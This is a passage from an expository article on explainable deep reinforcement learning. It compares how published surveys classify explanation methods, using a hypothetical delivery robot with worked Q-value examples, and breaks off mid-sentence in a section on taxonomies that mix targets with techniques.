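# Surveys of explainable deep reinforcement learning: how its methods are classified, how they differ and what is missing

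## What a deep reinforcement learning agent is, and what there is to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, without being shown the right ones. Deep reinforcement learning adds a neural network that chooses the actions or guides the choice. Such agents have beaten people at Go, chess and Atari video games, and researchers have applied the technique to robot arms, traffic signals and computer clusters. But it is hard to tell why an agent acts as it does, because its network may hold millions of numerical parameters with nothing to indicate what each one means.

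Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the study of how to make these agents understandable to people. Since 2020 researchers have written more than a dozen surveys of it, which classify the same methods in different ways. These differences are easier to follow if you know what an agent computes and which parts of the computation a person might ask about.

### The formal model

The usual mathematical description of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, builds it from five parts:

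- a set of states s, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions a;
- a transition function p(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function r(s, a), a number for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model also assumes that the agent observes the complete state. A variant, the partially observable MDP, is used when the agent, such as a robot with one camera, observes only part of it.

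A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It assigns each state either one action or a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return. Discounting keeps the sum finite, since no return can exceed the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

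Explanations rely mainly on two further quantities. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s, whatever the policy would have chosen, and then follows the policy.

A hypothetical delivery robot can take three actions. In state A, it is halfway across a road and a car is coming. In state B, it is on a quiet stretch of pavement.

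| State | Forward | Left | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (on the road, car approaching) | 8 | 6 | −10 |
| B (quiet pavement) | 8 | 7.5 | 7 |

The robot takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it goes forward in both states, and V is 8 in both. But stopping would lower its expected return by 18 points in A and by only 1 in B.

The 7 for stopping in B could come about like this. Suppose that a pause of one time step costs 0.2 in reward and leaves the robot where it was, in B, from where it can expect 8. With γ = 0.9 the value of stopping is then −0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7. An untrained agent doesn't have these numbers and must estimate them from experience. One classic method is Q-learning, whose rule Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives as

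Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state and α, the learning rate, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. If the estimate for stopping in B stood at 5 and α were 0.5, one pause there would move it halfway to 7, that is to 6.

A small grid world needs only a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Camera images vary too much for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes in the state and outputs an estimated Q-value for every action at once. Actor-critic methods, such as asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), use a network to learn both a policy, the "actor", and a value estimate, the "critic". *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) explains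 that PPO limits each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one, and that it relies on estimates of the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would achieve on average. For the robot, stopping in A has an advantage of −18.

The choice of algorithm affects what there is to explain. A DQN robot outputs all three Q-values for state A. A PPO robot might output only probabilities, say 97% forward and 3% left, and a single value for the whole state. A method that needs Q-values would then have to get them some other way. In both cases the numbers are the network's estimates and can be wrong. An explanation that cites the −10 accounts for the robot's choice even if the car would have braked.

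### What one can ask about the robot

Someone who watches the robot in state A may ask why it went forward. The answer "because 8 is more than 6" is true but nearly useless. The person probably wants to know what in the camera image led to this choice, what would have had to be different for the robot to turn left, or whether the 8 reflects a fast delivery, an avoided collision, or both.

A city official deciding whether to allow a hundred such robots has less interest in that one crossing. The official's question is what the robot does in general, for instance whether it ever stops on a road. And an engineer who dislikes the behaviour will ask how it came about. Perhaps the simulator staged many collisions with stationary robots and hardly any with moving ones, and the −10 reflects that. (Bekkemoen divides the possible questions more finely, into six types.)

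The form of an explanation should also depend on its audience. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) distinguishes domain experts, affected users, developers, executives and regulators, and points out that an explanation that suits one group can be worthless to another. For developers, it stresses debugging. An agent's behaviour depends on the reward function, the encoding of its observations, the network and the training algorithm, and a fault in any of these can produce much the same observed behaviour.

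Bekkemoen argues that a high return is not enough assurance, because it may leave out problems that arise in real use but that designers find difficult or impossible to write down as a formula. If the robot's reward counts parcels and minutes but not how often cyclists have to brake, the robot can have an excellent score and still be dangerous to cyclists.

### How this differs from explaining an image classifier

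Most earlier work on explaining neural networks dealt with supervised learning, where the network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. In the standard case, an image classifier labels a picture "dog", and an explanation marks the part of the picture that the label depended on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts supervised learning with the situation of an agent that never receives the correct action, only a reward after acting, which may be late, rare or noisy.

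The robot's move in A decides which state it faces next, but a classifier's label for one picture has no effect on the next picture. For this reason, according to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent's decision can have causes in its past or its future, whereas the parameters and input features are enough to explain a classifier's prediction.

In an MDP the policy depends only on the current state, so in one sense everything that determines the robot's choice in A is present in A. But the 8 is a forecast of a delivery some minutes away, and anyone who inspects the network at the moment of choice will find the number but not the delivery. Bekkemoen similarly points out that policies simple enough for people to read directly show which action goes with which state but omit the later consequences.

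If the reward for a parcel arrives two hundred steps after the crossing, it is hard to tell which of the two hundred actions earned it. This is the credit assignment problem, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats as a basic challenge of learning from late or sparse rewards. Explaining the agent's behaviour raises the same problem, because an account of why the delivery succeeded has to divide the credit among the actions.

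Statistical learning theory usually assumes that data points are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. An agent's training data violate this assumption because each action affects what the agent observes afterwards. Suppose the robot turned left a few times early in training, got stuck, and rarely tried it again. Its low estimate for "left" rests on little evidence, and it gathers little more because the estimate is low. An explanation of how a classifier came to behave as it does can at least refer to a fixed set of pictures, whereas the robot's training data were partly produced by earlier versions of its own policy.

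The older tools are still useful. If we treat the state as the input and the action as the label, the robot in A is a classifier that has just output "forward", and a method built for classifiers can mark the car in the camera image. Milani, Topin and colleagues observe in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that many XRL methods work this way. These methods explain what mattered in the present scene, but not the 8 itself.

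### The shared vocabulary

The surveys disagree about categories but roughly agree on the few terms below. Their use of "interpretability" and "explainability" varies more. Many authors treat the two as synonyms, but Bekkemoen uses "interpretability" for systems that people can understand by inspection and "explainability" for systems that actively explain themselves.

Intrinsic interpretability usually means that the policy itself has a form people can read. If the robot ran on a small decision tree ("on a road, go forward; on a pavement with the way blocked, turn left; otherwise, go forward"), the tree would be both the policy and its explanation. DQN and PPO do not produce such policies. Bekkemoen uses "intrinsic explainability" differently, for agents modified before training to produce explanations.

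A post hoc explanation is made after training, for a policy that people cannot read directly. For example, a saliency map is a picture of the agent's input that marks the parts the agent's output depends on most. For the robot in A, it might highlight the approaching car.

A local explanation concerns one decision in one state, such as "it went forward in A because stopping there has a value of −10". A global explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole, such as "it never stops on a road, and on pavements it takes the shortest open route". *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) combines both distinctions to classify methods.

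A surrogate model is a readable model that imitates an unreadable policy. To make one for the robot, an engineer would run the network in many states, record its action in each, and fit a decision tree to the record. Milani and colleagues describe this as turning the problem into ordinary classification, in which the tree learns to reproduce the actions of an expert, the network. The tree looks just like an intrinsically interpretable policy, but it is a post hoc explanation because the network still controls the robot.

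Explanations therefore need a measure of fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the agent actually computes or does. For a surrogate, the simplest measure is agreement. If the tree picks the same action as the network in 950 of 1,000 test states, its fidelity is 95%. This figure can mislead because it counts all mismatches equally. The 50 mismatches might all resemble state B, where the two actions differ by at most one point of expected return, or state A, where the tree chooses "stop" instead of "forward" and an error matters most. Milani and colleagues add that even a good surrogate explains the approximation, not the original policy. Cheng and colleagues report that for explanations that aren't surrogates, researchers commonly test fidelity by removing what the explanation marks as important and checking whether the agent's performance drops.

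### The surveys from 2020 to 2026

Bekkemoen traces attempts to explain what AI systems do to the expert systems of the early 1970s, such as the medical program MYCIN. The current interest is due in good part to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which launched its programme on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in May 2017. According to Milani and colleagues, the programme spurred interest in explaining reinforcement learning as its scope widened from supervised learning to other tasks.

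Puiutta and Veith published the first survey three years later, in May 2020. They knew of no other overview of XRL methods, and Bekkemoen also considers theirs the first. It covered 15 studies by Bekkemoen's count. Heuillet and colleagues followed that August with a survey of 19, and a third survey from 2020, by Alharin and colleagues, covered 53.

At least five more surveys appeared in 2022. Milani and colleagues chose 49 representative papers from 92 candidates and classified them by the part of the learning problem they explain. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) separated immediate from long-term consequences, and *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) grouped work by application, from video games to vehicle guidance. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposed four new categories, and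 a fifth review covered only counterfactual explanations. By late 2023, the literature was large enough for Bekkemoen to review ten earlier reviews along with 189 studies.

Part of the growth in these counts comes from differences in the surveys' inclusion criteria. Bekkemoen searched five databases systematically and accepted only peer-reviewed work, while Milani and colleagues aimed only for a sample. Both excluded multi-agent systems. A larger count therefore does not by itself show that the field grew at the same pace, though Bekkemoen's count of papers by year suggests rising interest.

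Some more recent surveys cover new topics, while others focus on a single application field. Cheng and colleagues include the use of reinforcement learning to train large language models. *Towards transparent 6G AI-RAN* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, January 2026) covers only agents that allocate capacity in sixth-generation mobile networks, and groups the methods to suit that task.

The broadest general survey is Saulières's, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026. It runs to 88 pages, draws on 12 earlier surveys and reviews more than 250 papers. Its selection of papers ends in 2024, so it omits the newest methods. Saulières found no consensus on how to classify XRL methods and proposed a new taxonomy.

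## Classifying by when the explanation is made and how much it covers

The oldest way of sorting XRL methods borrows distinctions that researchers had already drawn for explanations of classifiers. A method is intrinsic or post hoc, and its explanations are local or global. It is also either model-specific, meaning it works for only one kind of model, or model-agnostic, meaning it works for any kind. Puiutta and Veith were the first to set out this scheme clearly for reinforcement learning, and many later surveys keep part of it.

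### The two-by-two grid

Puiutta and Veith adapted their scheme from a 2018 survey of explainable AI by Adadi and Berrada. It classifies methods by when the explanation is made, which separates intrinsic models from post hoc methods, and by whether the explanation is global or local in scope. In this scheme, a local explanation may cover a single decision or a group of decisions.

The distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic methods has no separate axis because, in their view, it usually matches the distinction between intrinsic and post hoc methods. A readable decision tree is intrinsic and explains only itself, whereas an engineer can fit a post hoc surrogate tree to the recorded actions of any agent. But Bekkemoen points out that some post hoc methods need the network's gradients, which show how a small change in each input would change the output. These methods don't work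 on models without gradients, so they aren't fully model-agnostic.

Puiutta and Veith placed 15 methods in the grid and described one from each cell in detail:

| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | Policies written as readable programs (PIRL) | Hierarchical policies with named steps |
| **Post hoc** | Linear model U-trees | Causal model of what actions bring about |

Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL) restricts the policy to programs in a language that people can read. Verma and colleagues, who developed it, first trained an ordinary network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a program that behaved as much like the network as possible. Surrogate trees are made by imitation in much the same way, but PIRL is intrinsic because the program itself then drives the car, setting the steering, gear, clutch, brake and acceleration. Whether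 a method is intrinsic therefore depends less on when the explanation is made than on whether the readable model is the one that acts.

The hierarchical agent of Shu and colleagues carries out instructions such as "stack blue" in the video game Minecraft. It breaks each instruction into named steps ("find blue", "get blue", "put blue"), so an observer can always see which step it is on. This explains the current action but not the rest of the policy, which is presumably why Puiutta and Veith classify the method as local.

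Liu and colleagues fitted a linear model U-tree, a decision tree with a linear formula at each leaf, to the Q-values of a trained network. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the car's velocity had an influence score of 377 in the tree and its position 171. Like any surrogate, the tree is a post hoc explanation.

For the remaining cell, Madumal and colleagues started from a graph of how quantities in the strategy game StarCraft II affect one another, and fitted equations to it while the agent trained. If a user then asks why the agent did not build barracks, the method compares the effects of barracks with those of the supply depot that the agent built instead, and reports that the depot does more for the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

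Puiutta and Veith review 15 methods, of which only three are intrinsic, and infer that it is easier to simplify a complex model than to build a simple one. They found their papers through Google Scholar and call the list non-exhaustive, so the count is only weak evidence for this.

### How later surveys changed the scheme

Four later surveys keep both distinctions but give them different weight: those by Heuillet and colleagues, Bekkemoen, Krajna and colleagues (*Explainability in reinforcement learning*), and Vouros (*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

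| Survey | Built in or added afterwards | One decision or overall behaviour | Further distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | Intrinsic or post hoc | Local or global | Model-specific or model-agnostic, in passing |
| Heuillet and colleagues | Transparent or post hoc | Noted for each paper | Learning technique, audience |
| Vouros | A readable model replaces part of the agent, or learns from it | Outcome or model explanation | Policy or objectives, model inspection |
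| Krajna and colleagues | Intrinsic or post hoc | Local or global | Time horizon, environment, type of policy, number of agents |
| Bekkemoen | Interpretable agent, intrinsic explainability or post hoc explainability | Noted for each study | Two kinds of local scope, how the explanation reaches the user |

Heuillet and colleagues divide methods into transparent and post hoc, following a more general survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Heuillet's group defines a transparent algorithm as one that is understandable by itself, yet most of the methods they put in this category are neural networks. Some learn a compact description of the state, such as a position (x, y) from raw pixels. Others learn an explanation along with the policy, or have the agent set itself subgoals that people can follow. The post hoc category includes saliency maps and statistics about the agent's interaction with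 its environment.

An engineer can learn more from a network that outputs a separate Q-value for each type of reward than from one that outputs a single total. But nobody can see from its weights how it computes these values. So in practice, "transparent" in this survey means designed with explanation in mind, which is a weaker property than being readable. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois et al., 2024) makes a stricter distinction, treating interpretability as an intrinsic property of a model and explainability as an operation that someone performs afterwards.

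Bekkemoen puts the modified networks in a separate category, which he calls intrinsic explainability. His "interpretable agents" have a policy simple enough to read, such as a set of rules or a short formula, and his "post hoc explainability" covers everything that leaves the agent unchanged. What Puiutta and Veith call intrinsic is therefore closest to Bekkemoen's interpretable agents. Of the 189 studies in Bekkemoen's survey, 18 belong to interpretable agents, 61 to intrinsic explainability and 112 to post hoc explainability, with a slight overlap.

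Post hoc methods are still more common, but how much more depends on what counts as built-in explainability. Fewer than 10% of the studies have methods that qualify if the policy itself must be readable, compared with about 40% if the modified networks also count.

Vouros reworks the scope axis by taking definitions that other researchers wrote for prediction models and adapting them to agents, which gives three problems. The model explanation problem is to explain the overall logic of the agent's behaviour, and the outcome explanation problem is to explain the reasons for its response in a particular state. The model inspection problem requires only showing what is inside the agent's networks, whether or not this helps anyone understand its behaviour.

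Vouros defines global and local explanations formally. Let θ be the parameters of the policy, φ those of the agent's model of the reward, and E the environment. A function f extracts usable information from the parameters, such as Q-values or the importance of input features. A global explanation comes from an interpretable model c(f(θ), f(φ); E). A local one comes from c(f(θ), f(φ), s; E), which also takes the current state s. Either kind can explain the policy (how the agent acts) or the objectives (what it is trying to achieve). Vouros also treats scope as a matter of degree, since the response to be explained may be one action, a stretch of the agent's path or a whole skill.

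Vouros also finds intermediate cases on the timing axis. An interpretable model can learn from the agent after training or during it. Learning during training can make training unstable, because the model has to follow an agent that is still changing. Vouros calls the procedure mimicking if the interpretable model learns from the agent's recorded behaviour and values, and distillation if it draws directly on the agent's internal models. He admits that other researchers don't separate the two so clearly.

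Krajna and colleagues keep the original axes and add four. The most important is the time horizon. A reactive explanation refers only to the immediate moment, while a proactive one refers to what the agent can expect later. For a self-driving car that stopped, "a pedestrian appeared in front of it" is reactive and "otherwise it would have hit the pedestrian" is proactive. The other three axes are whether the environment is deterministic or random, whether the policy is deterministic or random, and whether there is one agent or several.

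### The case for the borrowed axes

Suppose a company wants to check a working delivery robot before deploying it. According to Bekkemoen, only post hoc methods will do if the company is unwilling to train or fine-tune the robot again, so it can rule out intrinsic methods before comparing individual ones. Many post hoc methods need only the robot's outputs, so the company may not have to look inside the network. But they tend to need more access to the environment, because someone has to run the trained robot in a simulator or have recordings of it.

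Researchers can also use this classification to state their positions. *Perspectives For Direct Interpretability In Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) argues for post hoc explanations taken directly from trained models, reasoning that intrinsically interpretable models scale poorly to complex tasks and multi-agent systems.

Retraining may not be worthwhile if it makes an agent perform worse. Puiutta and Veith expect a trade-off between readability and performance. Vouros warns against choosing a design on that assumption, and Bekkemoen reports that agents with built-in explanation mechanisms often perform as well as unmodified ones or better. Bekkemoen adds that these results hold only for the training algorithms that researchers tried. Researchers also have little reason to publish a modification that made their agent worse, so the published results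 may make these methods look somewhat better than they are.

Another advantage is the vocabulary shared with the rest of explainable AI. Someone who knows from image classifiers what a post hoc, local explanation is can apply the term to the robot. Vouros adapted existing definitions to connect the two fields. Dorsch and Moll (2025) also borrow a framework of reasons, confidence and counterfactuals that was originally meant for supervised learning. Bekkemoen revised his taxonomy many times to fit 189 studies, yet its top level still resembles those of general surveys of explainable AI. This is some evidence that the division suits the material, but it is weakened by the fact that he consulted those surveys while building the taxonomy.

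Finally, the grid is easy to remember because it has only four cells. Its scope axis also matches the difference between what the city official and the bystander at the crossing want to know. Puiutta and Veith cite a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which users tended to prefer explanations of the policy to explanations of single actions, so scope seems to matter to users too.

### What the grid leaves out

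Because there are so few categories, very different methods share them. Bekkemoen observes that surrogate trees and policy summaries, which are small sets of states or clips chosen to show how an agent behaves, are both global, but only a tree can explain why the agent took a particular action. He finds the same mixture in Vouros's category of policy explanation.

A deeper objection is that the grid leaves out what is specific to reinforcement learning. Krajna and colleagues criticize earlier surveys for classifying the field only with categories from general explainable AI. Milani and colleagues wanted a taxonomy that puts the reinforcement learning setting first, so they sort methods by the part of the learning problem they explain. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and Saulières also classify methods first by what they explain.

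After training, an engineer produces three explanations of the delivery robot's choice to move in front of the approaching car, where its expected return is 8. The first is a saliency map that marks the car. The second divides the 8 into 9 for the expected delivery and −1 for the risk of a collision. The third lists the simulated collisions from which the robot learned that stopping here is worth −10. All three are post hoc and local, so they belong in the same cell of the grid, although the first concerns the camera image, the second the reward and the third the training experience. The grid would leave out less for an image classifier, which has no future reward to divide up.

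Defenders of this classification can reply that more axes could be added, as some surveys have done. Krajna and colleagues' time horizon separates explanations that mention the future from those that don't. Bekkemoen draws a similar line between two kinds of local scope and also records whether an explanation uses the transition or reward function. Vouros's distinction between policy and objectives would separate the saliency map from the division of the 8. Neither the six axes of Krajna and colleagues nor Bekkemoen's additions mark explanations that refer to training experience, such as the list of collisions, though someone could add an axis for that too.

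But each new axis with two values doubles the number of cells. Six such axes make 64 cells, more than twice the 28 papers that Krajna and colleagues reviewed. Three of the axes they added describe the agent and its task, not the form of the explanation, though they can still affect what a good explanation looks like. If a policy goes forward with a probability of 97% and left with 3%, a left turn may be due to chance, in which case it would be a mistake to search the camera image for the reason.

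Krajna and colleagues sort the papers they review first into reactive and proactive, a distinction that comes from sequential decisions, and list scope and timing in table columns. The reply therefore works, but it makes scope and timing secondary. An engineer can still use them to tell whether a finished robot needs retraining.

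## Classifying by the part of the learning problem that is explained

Another kind of taxonomy classifies methods by the part of the reinforcement learning process they explain. An agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and learns from what happens, and an explanation can concern any of these steps. The surveys by Milani and colleagues, Qing and colleagues (*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*), Cheng and colleagues, and Glanois and colleagues (*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*) all classify methods this way, but they divide the process at different points.

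### The present state, the learning process and long-term behaviour

Milani and colleagues group methods by what an explanation tells people about the agent. They use three categories:

- feature importance, which identifies the features of the current state that affected the choice of action;
- learning process and MDP, which covers the training experiences, or the parts of the MDP such as the reward, that led to the behaviour;
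- policy level, which describes what the agent does over the long term.

The survey covers only published work with explainability or interpretability as a stated goal, and it leaves out papers that explain the environment but not the agent.

Feature importance also includes policies that people can read, because such a policy shows which features lead to which action. Some of these policies are readable from the start. CUSTARD, a method by Topin and colleagues, adds new actions to the agent's task, such as choosing which feature a decision tree should test next, so the agent builds a tree as it learns. Other methods convert a finished network. VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues, fits decision trees to the network's choices and samples training states by how much expected return the worst action would lose, V(s) − min Q(s, a). For the delivery robot this is 18 on the road and 1 on the quiet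 pavement, so VIPER gives more weight to road states when it trains the tree.

The remaining methods in this category explain each action but leave the policy itself unreadable. The explanation is usually a saliency map or a sentence, but Olson and colleagues generate a counterfactual state, which shows the smallest change that would have made the agent act differently. Hayes and Shah produce sentences by filling in templates, while Ehsan and colleagues train a system on explanations that people wrote for actions. Milani and colleagues warn that explanations learned from people in this way can be plausible without reflecting how the agent decided. For example, the robot's system might produce "I wanted to get out of the car's way" because people tend to write such things, even if the network had reacted to a lane marking.

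In the "learning process and MDP" category, the most common approach is to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions and base explanations on it. Yau and colleagues have the agent predict what will follow from its current state and proposed action, so the robot could show that it expects to reach the far kerb before the car arrives. Cruz and colleagues use a memory of past episodes to estimate each action's chance of success, so an explanation could be that the chosen action has an 85% chance and the alternative 38%.

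In another approach in the same category, the designer writes the reward function before training as a sum of meaningful terms, R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a), one for each type of reward c. The Q-value then splits in the same way, into Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a). For example, the robot's Q-value of 8 could be split into 9 for the delivery and −1 for the risk of a collision.

The category also includes methods that trace behaviour to individual training experiences. Gottesman and colleagues count an experience as influential if removing it would change the estimated Q-values a lot. This can show whether the data were sufficient and what kind is missing. Dao and colleagues record the states that mattered most for a policy's individual decisions, but Milani and colleagues point out that an engineer cannot work out from this alone how to change the training to remove an unwanted behaviour.

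Policy-level explanations are, in their view, important but less studied. Amir and Amir summarise an agent's behaviour with stretches that contain important states, measuring a state's importance by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. Koul and colleagues convert a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier observations, into a finite state machine, a diagram of a limited number of memory states and the transitions between them. Other methods group similar states. TLdR, by Sreedharan and colleagues, builds a graph of landmarks, which are conditions the agent must satisfy on its way to the goal. For the robot, these might be "parcel loaded", "road crossed" and "at the door".

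The classification depends on what a person sees rather than on the underlying calculation. If the robot always takes the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) equals max Q(s, a), and Amir and Amir's gap is the same as VIPER's. VIPER is classified as a feature importance method because it uses the gap to train a tree, while Amir and Amir's summary is classified as policy level because they use the gap to pick clips.

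Milani and colleagues also compare the drawbacks of the categories. Feature importance explains individual actions but not plans or subtasks. Policy-level explanations cover plans and subtasks but have to leave out detail. Explanations of the learning process and MDP generally need extra information or extra learning during training, and a company with a finished robot cannot go back and split the reward used in training. The part that someone wants explained therefore partly determines when they have to start preparing, which the older distinction between intrinsic and post hoc methods addressed directly.

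### Agent, reward, state and task

Qing and colleagues also want categories that come from reinforcement learning, but they object that Milani and colleagues' categories overlap. They classify each method by the component it mainly explains: the agent model, the reward, the state or the task.

The agent model is the part that makes the decisions. Some methods in this category express its policy or Q-values in a readable form. Maes and colleagues searched for short formulas that yield Q-values, but the number of possible formulas grows so fast that they had to limit the search to a few variables and operations. Other methods add a separate mechanism that generates explanations. One of these, Verily, uses formal verification to check mathematically whether a network meets a stated requirement, and produces a counterexample if it doesn't. For example, a city official who requires that the robot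 never stop on a road would get a specific road scene in which it does.

Methods that explain the reward either decompose it, as above, or shape it, which means designing a reward that people can understand from the start. Mirchandani and colleagues use human instructions to turn a sparse reward into a dense one. The robot, which previously earned a reward only when the parcel arrived, might now also earn one for reaching the kerb and another for crossing. A readable reward shows what the designer asked for, but the network may have learned something else. Qing and colleagues suggest that one could check this by changing the reward in a way that goes against the explanation and seeing whether the agent's performance drops quickly.

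Their reward category also covers teams of agents, which Milani and colleagues exclude. If ten robots share one reward, someone may want to know how much each contributed. Several of these methods use the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what a member adds across the different groups it could join. The computation needed to find its exact value grows exponentially with the number of agents.

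State explanations differ by the time they refer to. They may identify past states that influenced the agent, features of the current observation that matter, or future states the agent predicts. The last category, the task, covers agents that break a complex job into subtasks. A high-level agent assigns each subtask to a low-level agent, and people can read the assignment as an explanation. The Minecraft agent with its named steps is organized this way.

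Qing and colleagues add a theme that runs across the four categories: agents that learn with the help of human knowledge, such as annotated examples or commands given during training. They argue that earlier surveys neglected this work and that human knowledge improves both performance and explainability. By their own account, only a few papers have tried it, so the claim of improvement is stronger than the evidence for it. The theme also departs somewhat from explainability, because information passes from people to the agent, and an agent that accepts commands may still be impossible to understand.

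They consider readable agent models logically rigorous but often too abstract or mathematical for non-experts. They also worry that people without a background in reinforcement learning may find rewards hard to follow. Milani and colleagues are more hopeful about rewards, and cite work by Anderson and colleagues as evidence that explanations based on them may help laypeople.

### Levels of importance, and parts that people can read

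Cheng and colleagues divide explanations into four levels. A feature-level explanation marks the parts of the observation that influenced the agent. A state-level explanation marks the most critical steps in an episode, which is one complete run, such as one delivery. For the robot, those steps might be the two seconds on the road. A dataset-level explanation identifies the training examples that influenced the policy most. The model level covers policies that are understandable in themselves.

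They further divide state-level methods by where the evidence comes from. Some methods learn from recorded episodes which moments contribute to the reward, so they depend on the quality of the recordings and have trouble with states missing from them. Others, such as StateMask, interact with the environment. StateMask trains a second network that "blinds" the agent at certain steps by making it act at random, while trying to keep the final reward the same. Steps at which blinding does no harm are not critical. The robot could probably act at random for a moment on quiet pavement, but not in front of the car.

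This survey extends the field to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers often fine-tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences among answers provide the reward. Writing a text then counts as a series of decisions, and an explanation has to identify the data that made the model write as it does. Most of the dataset-level work that Cheng and colleagues discuss concerns language models, and they report that influence functions, one of the main techniques, have performed poorly on them. The dataset level therefore has few established methods for the robots and game-playing agents that most XRL work is about.

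Glanois and colleagues instead ask which parts of an agent people could read. They distinguish interpretable inputs, interpretable models of the transitions and rewards, and interpretable decision-making, because they focus mainly on models that are interpretable in themselves and less on post hoc explanation through a proxy such as a surrogate tree.

These can vary independently, as in the robot example. The robot's inputs would be readable if it received a list of objects with their distances and speeds instead of raw pixels. Its model of the environment would be readable if it predicted the car's position with an explicit formula. But it might still feed the list and the prediction into a large network that picks the action in a way nobody can follow. The grid's intrinsic category cannot record that an agent is readable in two of these three respects.

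| Survey | Categories | Scope | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance; learning process and MDP; policy level | Single agents; explainability or interpretability a stated goal | 49, from 92 candidates |
| Qing and colleagues | Agent model; reward; state; task | Single agents and teams; also learning with human knowledge | About 75 in the tables for the first three categories (2023 version) |
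| Cheng and colleagues | Feature; state; dataset; model | Deep reinforcement learning, including language models | About 25 in the chapter on techniques |
| Glanois and colleagues | Inputs; transition and reward models; decision-making | Mainly interpretability, less post hoc explanation | – |

### What these categories bring to light

Milani and colleagues' scheme separates the three explanations of the robot's crossing that shared one cell of the two-by-two grid. The saliency map is classed as feature importance, the division of the 8 as reward decomposition, and the list of simulated collisions as identifying training points. The last two still share a main category.

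Saliency maps and lists of influential training examples can also be used to explain an image classifier. Influence functions came to reinforcement learning from work on ordinary prediction models. But a classifier has no future reward, no forecast of its own effects and no plan. A taxonomy with categories for these helps researchers notice that they need explaining too.

The categories also show where researchers have focused. About half of the 49 papers that Milani and colleagues chose fall under feature importance, while 13 concern the learning process or MDP and nine the policy level. This fits their observation that researchers borrowed many XRL methods from supervised learning. Qing and colleagues similarly list more works that explain states (31, of which 18 deal only with the current observation) than works that explain rewards (11).

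These numbers come from papers selected for the surveys, so they give an impression of the field rather than a measurement. The feature importance count also overstates how much is borrowed from methods for explaining classifiers. It includes CUSTARD, which gets its tree by changing the MDP, and a classifier has no MDP to change. Even so, two surveys with different categories both found much more work on the present scene than on rewards, and moving a few disputed papers would not reverse that difference.

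A more practical benefit of separate categories is that they suggest ways to combine methods. Milani and colleagues propose combining reward decomposition with the search for influential training points. With reward decomposition alone, an engineer could see that the robot's estimated loss from collisions is 1 point. With the training points added, the engineer could also see which simulated collisions produced that estimate, and ideally which ones to remove to change it. The grid would not suggest this combination because it has no category for either method.

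### Same words, different meanings

The surveys use reinforcement learning terms in different ways, and "model" is the most confusing. In their formal account, Milani and colleagues use it to mean the transition and reward functions, in other words the environment. Glanois and colleagues likewise speak of transition and reward models. Qing and colleagues, however, use "agent model" to mean the part that makes decisions, and Cheng and colleagues' "model level" concerns the policy. An engineer who reports having "explained the robot's model" might therefore have shown how the robot expects cars to move, or might have replaced its network with a decision tree.

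The term "state" has a similar problem. For Qing and colleagues, a saliency map of the approaching car explains the state because it shows what mattered in the current observation. Cheng and colleagues call the same map a feature-level explanation and reserve the state level for explanations of which state mattered, such as the finding that the crossing was the decisive moment of the delivery. Both usages are reasonable, but adding up the "state" papers from both surveys would mix two different things, and saying that many methods explain states would mean little without naming the survey.

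Cheng and colleagues use "feature" for methods that highlight parts of the observation, and they put decision trees under the model level. Milani and colleagues' feature importance category also includes decision trees. They describe this category as an action-level view of the agent, since one can follow the tree for any given action. But a person who reads the whole tree learns what the agent does in every state, which is a global explanation in Puiutta and Veith's terms.

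Better definitions would remove much of this confusion, though each survey does define its own terms. The confusion causes problems mostly when people compare surveys or cite a category without its definition. The surveys still classify some methods differently even after accounting for differences in terminology.

### Targets mixed with techniques

A more serious difficulty is that the schemes are meant to classify methods by what they explain, but in places classify them by how they work. Milani and colleagues' category for converting recurrent networks, for example, covers a technique for one type of network, and the result could serve the same purpose as a graph of abstract states, which has a separate subcategory. Within feature importance, trees that the agent learned are separated from trees that someone fitted afterwards by when the readable policy was produced, which is the distinction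 between intrinsic and post hoc methods applied at a lower level.

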